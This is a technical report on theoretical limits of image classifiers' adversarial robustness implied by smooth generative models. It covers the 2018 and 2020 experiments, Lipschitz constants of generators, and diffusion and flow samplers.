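The bound is much closer to measured robustness in latent space, where it does not depend on the generator's smoothness. On SVHN, it is about 2.5 times the measured latent robustness. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that the isoperimetric inequality gives a baseline "on par with the robustness of best classifiers". This overstates the agreement for CIFAR-10, where the bound is 4.4 to 6.4 times the measured values. The networks are also less robust in latent space than they could be, since the best known division into ten equal classes would score about 0.013 on this scale.

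The gap in image distance is roughly the product of two factors, the gap in latent distance and the conversion from latent to image distance. For ResNet-18 on SVHN, the limit is 11.6 times the measured in-distribution robustness, with a factor of 2.6 from the latent gap and 4.4 from the conversion. For the adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10, the gap is a factor of 12, with 4.4 from the latent gap and 2.7 from the conversion. These are original calculations and only approximate, because the image closest to a label change need not come from the latent vector closest to one. They suggest that neither the shape of the classifiers' regions nor the smoothness estimate explains the whole gap.

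The second factor does not come entirely from looseness in the theorem, because a classifier with boundaries across steep directions could come closer to the limit if the task allowed such boundaries.

Adversarial training trains a network on perturbed images that an attack finds during training. It made the Wide ResNet ten times as robust to arbitrary perturbations, but raised its in-distribution robustness by only 41% and its latent robustness by 20%. Most of the improvement was therefore against perturbations that lead to images the generator cannot produce. The network's error rate also rose from 3.9% to 16.0%. Even after this training, the upper bound on robustness was 50 times the network's robustness to arbitrary perturbations.

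Fawzi and colleagues also report that, as classifiers become more complex, the ratio of in-distribution to unconstrained robustness approaches 2, the factor in their projection theorem. The ratio falls on SVHN, from 8.5 for LeNet to 2.2 for ResNet-101, but on CIFAR-10 it rises from 21 for VGG to 30 for the more accurate Wide ResNet. The theorem gives no reason to expect a trend, because it guarantees the factor of 2 only for classifiers that first project their input onto the generator's range, and these networks do not.

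### How the 2018 limits allow for steep places

Fawzi and colleagues calculated a limit on image distance using a modulus of continuity that may fail for a share κ of latent vectors. They subtracted κ from the share of data that the theorem guarantees to be vulnerable.

The subtraction leaves some freedom. Suppose the target is a quarter of the data and the chosen latent distance is 0.3. For ten equal classes, the theorem guarantees that 43% of latent vectors lie within 0.3 of a label change. This exceeds the target by 18 percentage points, so the estimate can ignore the steepest 18% of latent vectors. A longer latent distance would allow it to ignore more of them, but the images would also move further. Any choice gives a valid limit if the modulus is correct, and the lowest one is the most informative. (The printed algorithm subtracts in the opposite order, which is correct only if both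 of its probabilities refer to data that escape.)

For each of 100 random latent vectors, they searched within the chosen distance for the vector whose image differed most from the original vector's image. They ran 1,000 steps of gradient ascent, which repeatedly adjusts the vector to increase this difference. In the example above, the limit would be the image distance that 82 of the 100 results do not exceed.

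The SVHN limit is 3.6 times the CIFAR-10 limit, even though the latent limits are identical. The difference comes entirely from the two generators and the norms of their images, so it does not show that photographs of animals and vehicles are inherently harder to classify robustly than house numbers.

### Digits and ImageNet classes, 2020

Zhang and colleagues used conditional generators, so every generated image came with a true label. They could therefore measure errors as well as changed predictions, and train classifiers on exactly the distribution the theorem describes.

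For handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues trained an ACGAN, a GAN with an added classifier that helps it generate the requested class. For photographs, they used BigGAN, then a leading conditional generator, and selected ten ImageNet classes that correspond to those of CIFAR-10, such as airliner, jeep and bullfrog. BigGAN has 120 latent variables and produces 128 by 128 pixel images, which they reduced to 32 by 32. BigGAN's designers had drawn latent vectors from a truncated Gaussian, which excludes extreme values, but Zhang and colleagues used the standard Gaussian that the theorem requires.

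They estimated the local Lipschitz constants by sampling. For each class, the algorithm draws 1,000 latent vectors and 2,000 neighbours of each within a latent distance of 0.5. It divides the distance between each neighbour's image and the original image by the distance between their latent vectors, and keeps the largest ratio for each original vector. The estimate is the 99.9th percentile of these largest ratios, so δ, the share of latent vectors that may violate the limit, is 0.001.

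The highest estimates, averaged over ten runs, were 11.0 for digits (the 5s) and 14.9 for photographs (pickup trucks). The lowest were 7.8 for digits and 9.4 for photographs. The limits on robust accuracy use the highest estimates.

Zhang and colleagues used classifiers trained with three methods. The first, by Wong and colleagues, optimises a provable guarantee, but they used it only for digits because it did not scale well to the photographs. The second was adversarial training, and the third was TRADES, which explicitly balances accuracy on unperturbed images against stability under perturbation. To measure robust accuracy, Zhang and colleagues attacked each test image with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps in the direction that raises the classifier's loss and moves the image back within the permitted radius ε whenever a step takes it outside.

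| | Unperturbed | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Digits: theoretical limit** | – | 98.2% | 97.8% | 97.2% |
| Provable guarantee | 88.3% | 74.0% | 51.1% | 23.5% |
| Adversarial training | 97.2% | 93.1% | 83.5% | 58.9% |
| TRADES | 98.3% | 94.8% | 81.8% | 57.7% |
| **Photographs: theoretical limit** | – | 83.5% | 81.8% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial training | 82.1% | 67.8% | 47.1% | 23.4% |
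| TRADES | 83.4% | 68.5% | 49.1% | 27.8% |

The limits on robust accuracy for photographs are below 100% mostly because of the assumed error rate. Zhang and colleagues set this rate, α, at 15%, close to that of their best classifier, so robust accuracy cannot exceed 85% even without a perturbation. Perturbations of size 2 lower the limit by another 3 percentage points, but they lower the accuracy of the TRADES classifier by 34 points.

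Zhang and colleagues conclude that the theorem does not make adversarial examples inevitable for these images. They write that either better training can produce more robust classifiers or something else limits robust learning. The networks were small, with seven layers for adversarial training and TRADES, and the training sets had 50,000 or 60,000 images. There was clearly room for better training, but a classifier with robustness near the theorem's high limit may not exist.

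### Recalculating the 2020 limits

The previous section's formula for errors in every class applies to the photographs, but the formula for average errors does not, because it requires α to be no larger than any class's share of the data.

By this report's own calculation, the formula for errors in every class reproduces all three published limits. With α = 15%, L = 15 and ε = 2, the vulnerable share is at least

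Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.15) + 2/15) = Φ(−1.036 + 0.133) = 18.3%.

Subtracting this from 1 and adding δ = 0.1% gives 81.8%. The same calculation gives 83.5% for ε = 1 and 80.0% for ε = 3. The printed constant of 14.9 gives 79.9% for ε = 3, so Zhang and colleagues probably used a slightly larger unrounded value.

The published digit limits also match the formula for errors in every class, this time with α = 1.5% and L = 11. The average-error formula would have been valid here, because 1.5% is less than any class's share of the data.

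The optimisation behind the average-error formula still has a solution for photographs. The best arrangement mislabels every image in one class, which accounts for 10 of the 15 percentage points of error, and half the images in a second class, which accounts for the other 5. The resulting limits, also original calculations, are higher than the published ones.

| | ε | Error rate of at least α in every class | Error rate of at least α on average |
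|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1 | 98.2% | 98.4% |
| | 2 | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| | 3 | 97.2% | 97.9% |
| Photographs | 1 | 83.5% | 84.8% |
| | 2 | 81.8% | 84.6% |
| | 3 | 80.0% | 84.3% |

The best trained photograph classifier had an average error rate of 16.6%, so unless its errors were spread very evenly across classes, some classes had an error rate below 15%. In that case, only the higher limits apply to it, and the gap at ε = 2 is 35 points instead of 33.

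### The 2018 bound for a single digit generator

Zhang and colleagues use a single generator for all ten digits, with a local Lipschitz constant of 27. They state that the 2018 bound is vacuous for this generator at perturbations up to size 3, because its upper limit on robust accuracy is above 100%.

The simplified 2018 formula is also vacuous at ε = 3. The latent distance is 3/27, or 0.11, so the formula limits the share of robust data to 125%. With a constant of 27, it would remain vacuous until ε reached about 18.

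The exact sum is not vacuous. By this report's own calculation, if a classifier uses all ten labels equally often, the share of images within ε = 3 of a label change is at least

10 × (Φ(1.2816 + 0.1111) − 0.9) = 18%.

The corresponding shares are 6% at ε = 1 and 12% at ε = 2. The possible exceptions to the local Lipschitz condition reduce each share by at most 0.1 percentage points.

At ε = 3, the old theorem allows at most 82% of the images to keep their label, while the new theorem allows a robust accuracy of up to 97.2% on the ACGAN digits. The lower figure does not by itself make the old theorem stronger, because the old theorem counts every change of label and the new one counts only errors.

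### Attacks that stay within the generator's range

The PGD attack can reach images that the generator would never produce. Zhang and colleagues therefore also searched for errors among generated images near each test image. For a test image x of class y, this second attack looks for a latent vector z whose image g_y(z) lies within ε of x and which the classifier gives a label other than y. The true label of g_y(z) is y because g_y produces only images of that class.

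PGD cannot solve this problem directly. The search takes place in latent space, but the limit ε applies to the image, and there is no simple way to move a latent vector so that its image returns to the permitted radius. The attack instead minimises

‖g_y(z) − x‖ + λ · (a loss that falls as the classifier becomes more wrong),

where λ sets the balance between staying close to x and causing an error. After each success the algorithm lowers λ to look for a closer error, and after each failure it raises λ. It makes five such adjustments, with up to 10,000 steps of optimisation for each. An error counts only if the final image lies within ε of x.

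Zhang and colleagues applied both attacks to networks saved after every five rounds of training. They plotted robust accuracy and its theoretical limit against error rate. Robust accuracy under the in-distribution attack was much higher than under PGD and closer to the limit, especially for the photographs.

They take this as evidence that the data's intrinsic robustness is high and that current classifiers are far from reaching it. By their argument in the previous section, intrinsic robustness lies between a trained network's in-distribution robustness and the theoretical limit if the classes are far enough apart.

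The lower end of this range is less certain than the upper end. An attack can miss errors that exist, so the measured in-distribution robustness may be too high. For the photographs, a search from a random starting point did not find a latent vector whose image was within a small ε of the test image, even though the generator had produced the test image. Zhang and colleagues had to start the attack from the image's own latent vector. The gap may therefore have narrowed partly because the attack was weaker.

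PGD can overstate robustness too. AutoAttack, which combines four attacks, has become the standard test for networks trained to be robust. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 network that scored 51.31% under a 50-step PGD attack but only 42.43% under AutoAttack. A stronger attack on the 2020 classifiers could only have widened the gap between their measured robustness and the theoretical limits.

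### Why sampling underestimates L

A Lipschitz constant is a maximum, so sampling can underestimate it but not overestimate it. Zhang and colleagues state that their algorithm "gives an underestimate" and that computing the exact constant of a deep network is a difficult open problem. An underestimate of L makes ε/L too large and the limit on robust accuracy too low, so the published limits are only estimates and the true ones may be looser.

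The error can be substantial in many dimensions. A random step in a 100-dimensional latent space is nearly perpendicular to any particular direction, so it reveals little about how steep that direction is. Suppose the generator responds to only one of 100 latent directions. If it is equally steep everywhere, the algorithm's 2 million random steps would find about 48% of the true L. If the steep places are rare, only the 2,000 steps around each one help, and they typically find about 35%. With 17 equally steep directions out of 120 the estimate improves to about 66%, and if all directions are equally steep it is exact. (These are original calculations for generators that are nearly linear within the sampled radius.)

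Fawzi and colleagues use gradient ascent, which finds steep directions more efficiently because it follows the slope. But it can still stop at a local maximum, and they use only 100 latent vectors, so their limits are also likely to be too low.

Underestimating L affects the 2018 results much more than the 2020 results. The 2018 limit on image distance is roughly proportional to the generator's stretching, so if the true stretching were twice the estimate, the SVHN limit would rise from 0.36 to about 0.72. For the 2020 photographs at ε = 2, doubling L from 15 to 30 raises the limit only from 81.8% to 83.5%, and no value of L can raise it above about 85%. Sampling error therefore has little effect on the gap between this limit and the best classifier's 49.1%.

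Another method is to multiply the Lipschitz constants of a neural network's layers, which gives a number that is never below the constant of the whole network. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) warn in *Lipschitz Thinking* that this product is typically far too large. Using it for a generator would make the limits rigorous, but they would exclude very little. The 2018 limit could exceed any possible distance between images, and the 2020 limit would approach the assumed clean accuracy.

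### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

The networks in both sets of experiments are now outdated. The clearest measure of later progress comes from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests classifiers with AutoAttack. Its best-known task lets an attacker change each colour value of a CIFAR-10 photograph by up to 8/255, or about 3% of its range. RobustBench reports 59.53% robust accuracy for a 2019 model. The top entry, from 2024, reaches 73.71%, and its accuracy on unperturbed images is 93.68%. Its training data included an additional 300 million synthetic images.

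AutoAttack, a standard test, can overestimate robustness. It gives the runner-up a robust accuracy of 75.28%, higher than the top entry's, but a version of the attack adapted to the runner-up's unusual design reduces this to 73.10%.

The bounds in the 2018 and 2020 experiments use Euclidean distance, which RobustBench covers in a separate task with a radius of 0.5. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed that task's 20 robust models, which were published between 2019 and 2024. They averaged 76.36% robust accuracy and 91.79% accuracy on unperturbed images. The ten most robust models averaged 93.80% on unperturbed images, compared with 99.50% for the best ordinary classifier.

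These results cannot be compared directly with the 2020 limits, because the leaderboard uses real photographs, larger networks and a stronger attack, and its Euclidean radius is half the smallest one that Zhang and colleagues tested. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, a radius of 0.5 allows each pixel value to change by only about 2 out of 255 brightness levels. A fair comparison would require training classifiers with current methods on images from a generator and calculating the limit for that generator.

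Other recent work gives guarantees instead of attack results. Brau and colleagues describe networks with a known Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the classifier's scores can change. Dividing the difference between the two highest scores by √2 times this constant gives a radius, in Euclidean distance, within which the predicted label cannot change. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly with a guaranteed radius of at least ε. It is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy.

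A smooth classifier thus guarantees a minimum distance to a label change, while a smooth generator imposes a maximum. The minimum is useful only if the classifier's Lipschitz constant is not greatly overestimated. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) addresses this by building the network mainly from orthogonal matrices, which preserve lengths, so the product of the layers' constants only slightly overestimates the network's constant. These networks have up to about 2 billion parameters and achieve the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and several other datasets. On ImageNet with a radius of 1, they improve on earlier networks of this kind by up to 8%.

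## Which data distributions can a smooth generator produce?

The vulnerability bounds limit how robust a classifier can be, given the generator's Lipschitz constant L. The same inequality also limits how small L can be for a given data distribution. If a gap separates two classes, no generator with a finite L can produce both exactly. A generator with a finite L can produce two overlapping Gaussian clouds, but the L it needs grows so fast with the distance between them that the bounds soon become useless. A generator with a small L can produce data with a single peak in any number of dimensions.

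### Two groups with a gap between them

Suppose a share λ of the data lies in a set A, the rest lies in a set B, and every point of A is at least D away from every point of B. Suppose a generator with Lipschitz constant L produces this distribution exactly. Then the set of latent vectors it maps into A has Gaussian probability λ.

If we enlarge this latent set by a distance D/(2L), every vector in it produces a point within D/2 of A, so none produces a point in B. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the enlarged set has probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(λ) + D/(2L)), which is more than λ. The added vectors therefore have positive probability and produce points in neither A nor B, which contradicts the assumption that all the data lie in the two sets.

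Continuity alone forces the generator to map some latent vectors, and small balls around them, into the gap. The Lipschitz constant determines how much probability must land there.

Salmona and colleagues calculated a minimum error in total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set. If λ is the share of the larger group, the error is at least

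Φ(Φ⁻¹(λ) + D/(2L)) − λ.

For two equal groups, this is Φ(D/(2L)) − 1/2. With more than two groups, one can split them into two collections, choosing the split that gives the highest minimum.

For two equal groups, a calculation original to this report raises the minimum error to Φ(D/L) − 1/2. Let p and q be the probabilities that the generator gives to the two groups. The latent sets that produce the groups are at least D/L apart, so Φ⁻¹(p) + Φ⁻¹(q) is at most −D/L by the isoperimetric inequality. The error is smallest when one group gets its correct probability of 1/2 and the other gets Φ(−D/L), which is too low by Φ(D/L) − 1/2. If each group is a single point, a generator with one latent variable z attains this minimum by multiplying z by L and clipping the result to the range from 0 to D.

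| L | Minimum error from Salmona and colleagues' formula | Smallest possible error for two points |
|---|---|---|
| D | 19% | 34% |
| 10D | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 100D | 0.20% | 0.40% |

The error falls only in proportion to 1/L. Keeping it below 1% requires an L of at least 40D. With L = 40D, the 2018 theorem guarantees that 95% of the generated data lie within about 78D of a label change, although the two groups are only D apart.

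### Generators that may jump

The theorem of Fawzi and colleagues also applies to generators with sudden jumps, but it then cannot guarantee adversarial perturbations smaller than the jump. If a generator produces only points in two separate groups, A and B, with a gap of D between them, some latent vectors that lead to A lie arbitrarily close to vectors that lead to B. Their outputs are at least D apart, so the generator must jump by at least D, and the modulus of continuity ω(t) cannot fall below D however small t is.

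For example, a generator with one latent variable z might output z + 5 when z is positive and z − 5 when z is negative. Its outputs have a gap of 10, and ω(t) = 10 + t. For a classifier that uses two labels equally often, the theorem gives no guarantee at distances below 10. At a larger distance η, it guarantees that the vulnerable share of the data is at least 2Φ(η − 10) − 1. A classifier with its boundary at zero attains this bound exactly. No data point has a differently labelled generator output within 10, and 68% have one within 11.

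The lack of a guarantee below 10 is therefore correct for in-distribution robustness. An attacker who can perturb points outside the data distribution can succeed with a smaller perturbation, since some points are only slightly more than 5 from the boundary.

### Two Gaussian clouds

Gaussian clouds have no gap between them in the strict sense, because each extends over the whole space. They show how L grows as the data between two groups become rare.

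Salmona and colleagues derive the smallest possible L from a version of the isoperimetric inequality for boundaries. Take a set A with probability P(A), and let b be the density of data at its boundary, meaning the probability within a very small distance outside A divided by that distance. Then

L · b ≥ φ(Φ⁻¹(P(A))),

where φ is the standard normal density. This follows from the inequality for enlarged sets by letting the enlargement shrink to zero.

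Suppose two equally likely clouds have standard deviation σ in every direction and centres a distance D apart. Let A be the half-space on one side of the flat boundary midway between them. Its probability is 1/2, so the right-hand side is φ(0) = 1/√(2π). Both clouds have the same density at the boundary, so b = exp(−D²/(8σ²))/(σ√(2π)). Dividing gives

L ≥ σ · exp(D²/(8σ²)).

This minimum is exact, because Mikulincer and Shenfeld (2022), in *On the Lipschitz properties of transportation along heat flows*, constructed a map from a Gaussian to the two clouds with this constant. The exact constant comes from a revision of their paper, in which they credit ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with improving the key bounds and showing that the result is optimal.

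The table compares the vulnerability bound for this L with the actual share of data near the flat midway boundary. The comparison is an original calculation.

| Distance between centres | Smallest L | Guaranteed share within σ of a label change | Share within σ of the midway boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 1.6σ | 46% | 48% |
| 4σ | 7.4σ | 11% | 16% |
| 6σ | 90σ | 0.9% | 2.3% |
| 10σ | 268,000σ | 0.0003% | 0.003% |

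The low guarantees are partly correct, because well-separated clouds allow a robust classifier. If the centres are 6σ apart, no theorem that covers all classifiers could guarantee more than 2.3%. For very small perturbations the bound is exact, because the midway boundary determines L.

The bound becomes much too weak at larger distances, where it still assumes that the generator stretches by the full factor L. When the centres are 6σ apart, half of the data lie within 3σ of the midway boundary, but the theorem guarantees only 2.7%.

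An inexact generator can give a stronger guarantee than the exact one. Suppose the generator follows the exact map to the two clouds except in the middle, where it is a straight line with slope 10σ. Its total variation error is 6% (an original calculation). The general theorem of Salmona and colleagues implies an error of at least 3% for any generator with L = 10σ. For a classifier that divides the real data evenly, the vulnerability bound guarantees that nearly 8% of this generator's output lies within σ of a label change. The probability of any event differs between the generated and real distributions by at most the error, so at least 1.9% of the real data lie that close. This is twice the guarantee from the exact generator and not far below the 2.3% for the midway boundary.

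Salmona and colleagues also give a closed formula for the error on two Gaussian clouds, but the printed version is wrong. It gives a positive minimum error for every L, even though a generator with L = 90σ can produce clouds 6σ apart exactly. The two limits of the formula's second integral are identical, but the lower one should contain 2σ − 1 instead of 2σ + 1.

Unequal clouds need a somewhat smaller L. If the smaller cloud holds a share λ of the data, the formula becomes

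L ≥ σ · exp(D²/(8σ²) − Φ⁻¹(λ)²/2).

For λ = 10% and centres 6σ apart, this gives 40σ. The true minimum is higher, about 71σ by an original calculation, because the point where the data are rarest is somewhat closer to the smaller cloud than the midpoint is.

### Distributions that allow a small constant

The 2018 theorem requires only that a smooth generator exist. If some map with Lipschitz constant L turns a Gaussian into the data distribution, the bound applies to every classifier of those data, even if nobody can compute the map. Mathematicians have proved that such maps exist for several classes of distributions, mostly for reasons unrelated to classifiers.

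In the best-known result, published in 2000, Luis Caffarelli proved that a map with L = 1/√α can produce any distribution with density exp(−V), provided the second derivative of V is at least α > 0 in every direction. These distributions are called strongly log-concave. Each has a single peak, and its density falls away from there at least as fast as that of a Gaussian with variance 1/α. With α = 1 and two equal classes, 95% of the data must therefore lie within distance 2 of a label change, in any number of dimensions.

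Later work allows less regular distributions. *Heat flow, log-concavity, and Lipschitz transport maps* (Brigati and Pedrotti, 2024) adds to V a function H that may have bumps and dips but whose slope never exceeds ℓ. *Lipschitz regularity in Flow Matching and Diffusion Models* (Stéphanovitch, 2026) allows an added function whose values at two points differ by at most K·d^β, where d is the distance between the points and β is between 0 and 1. If β is below 1, the function can be infinitely steep at individual points.

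| Data | Condition | A map exists with L at most |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly log-concave | Second derivative of V at least α | 1/√α |
| Log-concave and bounded | Second derivative of V at least 0, on a convex set of diameter D | 0.82D |
| Mixture of Gaussians with standard deviation σ | Any two centres at most R apart | σ · exp(R²/(8σ²)) |
| Strongly log-concave with a Lipschitz change to V | Slope of the change at most ℓ | (1/√α) · exp(ℓ²/(2α) + 2ℓ/√α) |
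| Strongly log-concave with a rougher change to V | Change at most K · (distance)^β | A finite number that depends on α, β and K |

None of these constants depends directly on the number of dimensions, although a diameter often grows with it. The second and third rows come from Mikulincer and Shenfeld. Their constants are upper limits and can be far too high for a particular distribution. For points spread evenly in a 100-dimensional cube with side 1, the second row gives an upper limit of 8.2, while the generator in the second section that applies Φ to each latent variable has L = 0.40.

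Mikulincer and Shenfeld build their map by gradually turning the data into Gaussian noise and then following the points back. This resembles a diffusion model that generates images without adding randomness along the way. For a mixture with σ = 1, two neighbouring points can separate on the way back at a rate of at most e^(−2t)R²/4 times the distance between them, where t is time in the noising process. Integrating this bound over all t gives R²/8, the exponent in the table.

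Dai, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Lipschitz Transport Maps via the Föllmer Flow*, use an equivalent flow that takes one unit of time and has an explicit formula for its velocity. Their constant for mixtures is σ · exp(R²/(2σ²)), where R is now the radius of a ball containing all the centres. This matches Mikulincer and Shenfeld's constant for two clouds, but for ten clouds whose centres are all 6σ from one another, it is about 3,300σ, while Mikulincer and Shenfeld's is still 90σ.

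The exponential growth in the fourth row is unavoidable. Gwóźdź (2026), in *Caffarelli Estimates under Lipschitz Perturbations*, gives the example of a density on a line proportional to exp(ℓ|x| − x²/2). It has peaks at −ℓ and ℓ, and every map from a Gaussian to it has an L of at least exp(ℓ²/2). This is the same growth as for two Gaussian clouds with centres 2ℓ apart. (Brigati and Pedrotti print the example with the opposite sign in front of ℓ|x|, which gives a single peak and an L of at most 1.)

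The optimal transport map minimises the average squared distance that points move. Fathi, Mikulincer and Shenfeld conjectured that this map is also Lipschitz, with a constant that does not depend on the dimension, for a Gaussian whose log-density is changed by a function with slope at most ℓ. Gwóźdź proved this as his main result, with a constant that grows roughly like exp(4ℓ²). The vulnerability bound can use any map, so the smaller constant of Brigati and Pedrotti gives a stronger limit on robustness when ℓ is large.

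Stéphanovitch's result covers the widest class in the table but gives no number for L, and the constant can grow exponentially with the parameters. The data must also fill a convex region, so distributions with a gap are still excluded. Stéphanovitch proposes, among other next steps, extending the theory to data on a surface with fewer dimensions than the surrounding space, as researchers commonly assume for images.

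### The limit on tails

A Lipschitz generator can also produce extreme values only rarely. Along any direction in the data space, such as the brightness of one pixel, at least half of the data lie at or below the median. Enlarging this half by a distance t gives a set with probability at least Φ(t/L), so at most Φ(−t/L) of the data can lie more than t above the median. For t = 5L, this bound is about one data point in 3.5 million.

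*On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models* (Tam and Dunson, 2025) proves a similar limit on distances from the mean for any finite network with Lipschitz activation functions and Gaussian latent variables. The probability of a value more than t from the mean falls at least as fast as exp(−t²/C²), where C is proportional to L. A larger network can have a larger L, but its tails still eventually fall at this rate. The paper's C also grows with the number of outputs, which the direct argument above shows is unnecessary.

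This excludes distributions with heavier tails, such as the Cauchy distribution, whose extreme values are so common that it has no mean. It excludes even the exponential distribution, whose tail eventually exceeds Φ(−t/L) for any fixed L. Tam and Dunson extend the result to diffusion models with a finite number of steps by treating the noise from all the steps as a single latent vector.

In a test of this limit, GANs and a diffusion model trained on 10,000 points from a two-dimensional Cauchy distribution reproduced its centre well but none of its distant points. A GAN trained on 4,096 daily returns of two American stock indices from 2008 to 2024 captured the correlation between the indices, but its returns were much more concentrated than the real ones.

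The tail limit matters less for images because pixel values have a fixed range, but a related inequality still gives a minimum for L. Mikulincer and Shenfeld explain that if the generator is L-Lipschitz, any measurement of the data with slope at most 1 has variance at most L². L must therefore be at least the standard deviation of the data in every direction.

### Do natural images form separate groups?

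Salmona and colleagues described this as an open problem in 2022. They cite evidence that natural images lie on low-dimensional surfaces, but such a surface could be in one piece or many. A collection of photographs cannot directly show which, since any finite set of distinct images consists of isolated points.

They suggest that the success of generators without class labels on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, may be a sign that the faces form one group, or at least no well-separated groups. This is weak evidence because, by the calculation above, a generator with L = 40D could produce two groups with an error of only 1%, which might not be noticeable in its images.

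Salmona and colleagues found a similar indication in handwritten digits. They placed all the 3s and 7s from MNIST in a space where distance approximates how far ink must move to turn one image into another, and projected them onto the line through the average 3 and the average 7. The projected data showed no strong division into two groups, unlike an artificial dataset they made by adding noise to one 3 and one 7. This does not rule out a gap between the 3s and 7s, because separate sets can overlap when projected onto a line.

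ImageNet may be different. In 2021 a diffusion model produced the best ImageNet images yet made without class labels, and Salmona and colleagues knew of no GAN or variational autoencoder that matched it without labels. This could be because the images fall into separate groups, or because such a varied collection is hard to learn for other reasons.

Fawzi and colleagues conclude from their theorem that if people's judgements are robust to small perturbations, no smooth generator with many latent variables can model natural images. They suggest using generators that are not smooth and have few latent variables. For two equal classes, if half of the images are more than r from a change in the human label, L must be at least 1.5r. This excludes a smooth generator only if people's labels are stable and r is large compared with the L one hopes to achieve.

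The bounds depend more on how rare intermediate images are than on whether a gap is completely empty. If only 0.1% of images lie within r of a boundary that divides the data in half, any generator that produces this distribution exactly has an L of at least 800r. Using a separate generator for each class removes this requirement for boundaries between classes, but not for boundaries between distinct groups within a class, such as front and side views of the same kind of object if photographs from intermediate angles are rare.

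## How smooth are the generators in use?

Designers can train a generator to be smooth, but in experiments smooth generators fill the gaps between separate groups of data or leave some groups out. Most current image generators are diffusion or flow models, which reduce this problem by applying a fairly smooth network many times. The combined map can be very steep, which weakens the vulnerability bounds. Researchers have partly measured this steepness, but none of their papers computes a vulnerability bound for such a model.

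### Smoothness as a training choice

The Jacobian of a generator at a latent vector z is the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each latent variable. Its largest singular value is the largest factor by which the generator stretches a small step from z, and L is the highest value of this factor over all z.

Spectral normalisation limits L by dividing each layer's weight matrix by the matrix's largest singular value, so that no layer can stretch distances (*Deep Invertible Autoencoders for Dimensionality Reduction of Dynamical Systems*, 2026). If the activation functions don't stretch distances either, the whole network has an L of at most 1. GAN designers first constrained the discriminator, the network that learns to tell real images from generated ones. According to Salmona and colleagues, BigGAN and some other designs later applied spectral normalisation to the generator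 too.

Normalised weights do not guarantee a small Lipschitz constant L if other operations stretch distances. A residual connection, which adds a block's input to its output, can double distances. Zhang and colleagues estimated local Lipschitz constants of up to 14.9 for BigGAN.

A Jacobian penalty instead raises the training loss when the generator's stretching departs from a target. This discourages steep regions but doesn't rule them out.

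Training a variational autoencoder makes its decoder smoother without any explicit penalty. The encoder maps each image to a narrow distribution over latent vectors, and the decoder must reconstruct the image from a random sample. A steep decoder would turn small differences between samples into visible errors. *Variational Autoencoders* (2021) confirmed in small, fully connected networks that adjusting the encoder's noise gives soft control over the decoder's Lipschitz constant.

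### Two modes and three kinds of generator

Salmona and colleagues tested generators on data with two modes (separate peaks in density). Their simplest dataset had 50,000 numbers, drawn in equal proportions from Gaussians centred at −m and m with standard deviation 1. They trained a variational autoencoder and a GAN with the same generator architecture and one latent variable each, and a diffusion model of similar size.

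At m = 10, the autoencoder produced both modes but also many values between them. The GAN produced few values in between but missed parts of the data. The diffusion model avoided both faults.

The GAN's generator reached a much larger L than the autoencoder's decoder, which explains the difference. By the isoperimetric inequality, a generator that gives both modes equal weight must put at least 2Φ(m/(2L)) − 1 of its output between −m/2 and m/2. For m = 10, this minimum is 68% if L is 5 and 16% if L is 25. Salmona and colleagues found that both trained networks were close to the minimum for their Lipschitz constants.

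The 2018 theorem's guarantee for two equal classes at distance m/2 is the same expression. If a classifier splits the numbers at zero, the points within m/2 of a label change are those between −m/2 and m/2. The vulnerability bound is therefore nearly exact for these generators, but the real data almost never contain the points it counts.

Exact reproduction at m = 10 would require L = e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹. The constants of both networks fell far below the required value as m grew.

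With spectral normalisation, which kept L at or below 1, the GAN concentrated on one mode. At m = 10, giving both modes equal weight would have put over 99.9999% of its output between −5 and 5. When a gradient penalty was used to push L towards 5, 15 or 25, the GAN began to produce both modes as L rose, but its training became more prone to collapse. Concentrating on one mode also weakens the vulnerability bound, because a classifier may then give nearly all the generated data the same label.

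Salmona and colleagues repeated the comparison on images. One dataset contained 10,000 noisy copies of a single handwritten 3 and 10,000 of a single 7. The GAN and the autoencoder both failed to reproduce the noisy digits, even with 784 latent variables, one for each pixel. The diffusion model kept the two groups apart but produced them in the wrong proportions.

All three models did better on the real 3s and 7s from MNIST, perhaps because those digits are less clearly separated. The autoencoder still filled the space between them, and the GAN produced too narrow a range of digits. The diffusion model recovered the structure but again got the proportions wrong.

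In the one-dimensional test, the diffusion model's network had a much smaller Lipschitz constant than the GAN's generator, yet the diffusion model put less of its output between the modes. Salmona and colleagues attribute this to the model applying its network repeatedly, which can make the whole process far steeper than a single application.

### Generators made of many steps

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To generate an image, it starts from Gaussian noise and applies its network repeatedly, often dozens or hundreds of times. A flow model learns a velocity for each point and time, and moves the noise along these velocities until it becomes an image. If the sampler adds no further randomness, the whole process is one function from a Gaussian vector to an image. The 2018 theorem then applies if that function is smooth.

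The Lipschitz constant of a composition is at most the product of its steps' constants. Fifty steps that each stretch distances by 10% could stretch them by a factor of about 117. But the product can be much higher than the true constant, because different steps may stretch different directions. If one step doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next does the reverse, the product is 4 but the combined map leaves every distance unchanged.

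In *Fractals made Practical*, Dooms (2026) separates two opposing effects in each step of DDIM, a common deterministic sampler. The step first enlarges the noisy image by a fixed factor, which pushes neighbouring points apart. The network's noise estimate then usually pulls them together. The step shrinks all distances only if this pull exceeds a threshold that depends on the noise schedule.

For flow models, the limit on how much the generator can stretch distances grows exponentially with the velocity's Lipschitz constant. Kunkel (2025), in *Distribution estimation via Flow Matching with Lipschitz guarantees*, gives the example of a velocity λx on a line, which has Lipschitz constant λ. After one unit of time, the flow has multiplied every distance by e^λ, which is about 148 when λ = 5. *A Quantitative Approximation Framework for Flow Distillation in Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that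 the potential amplification is greatest for data with strongly separated modes, near the end of generation, when little noise remains.

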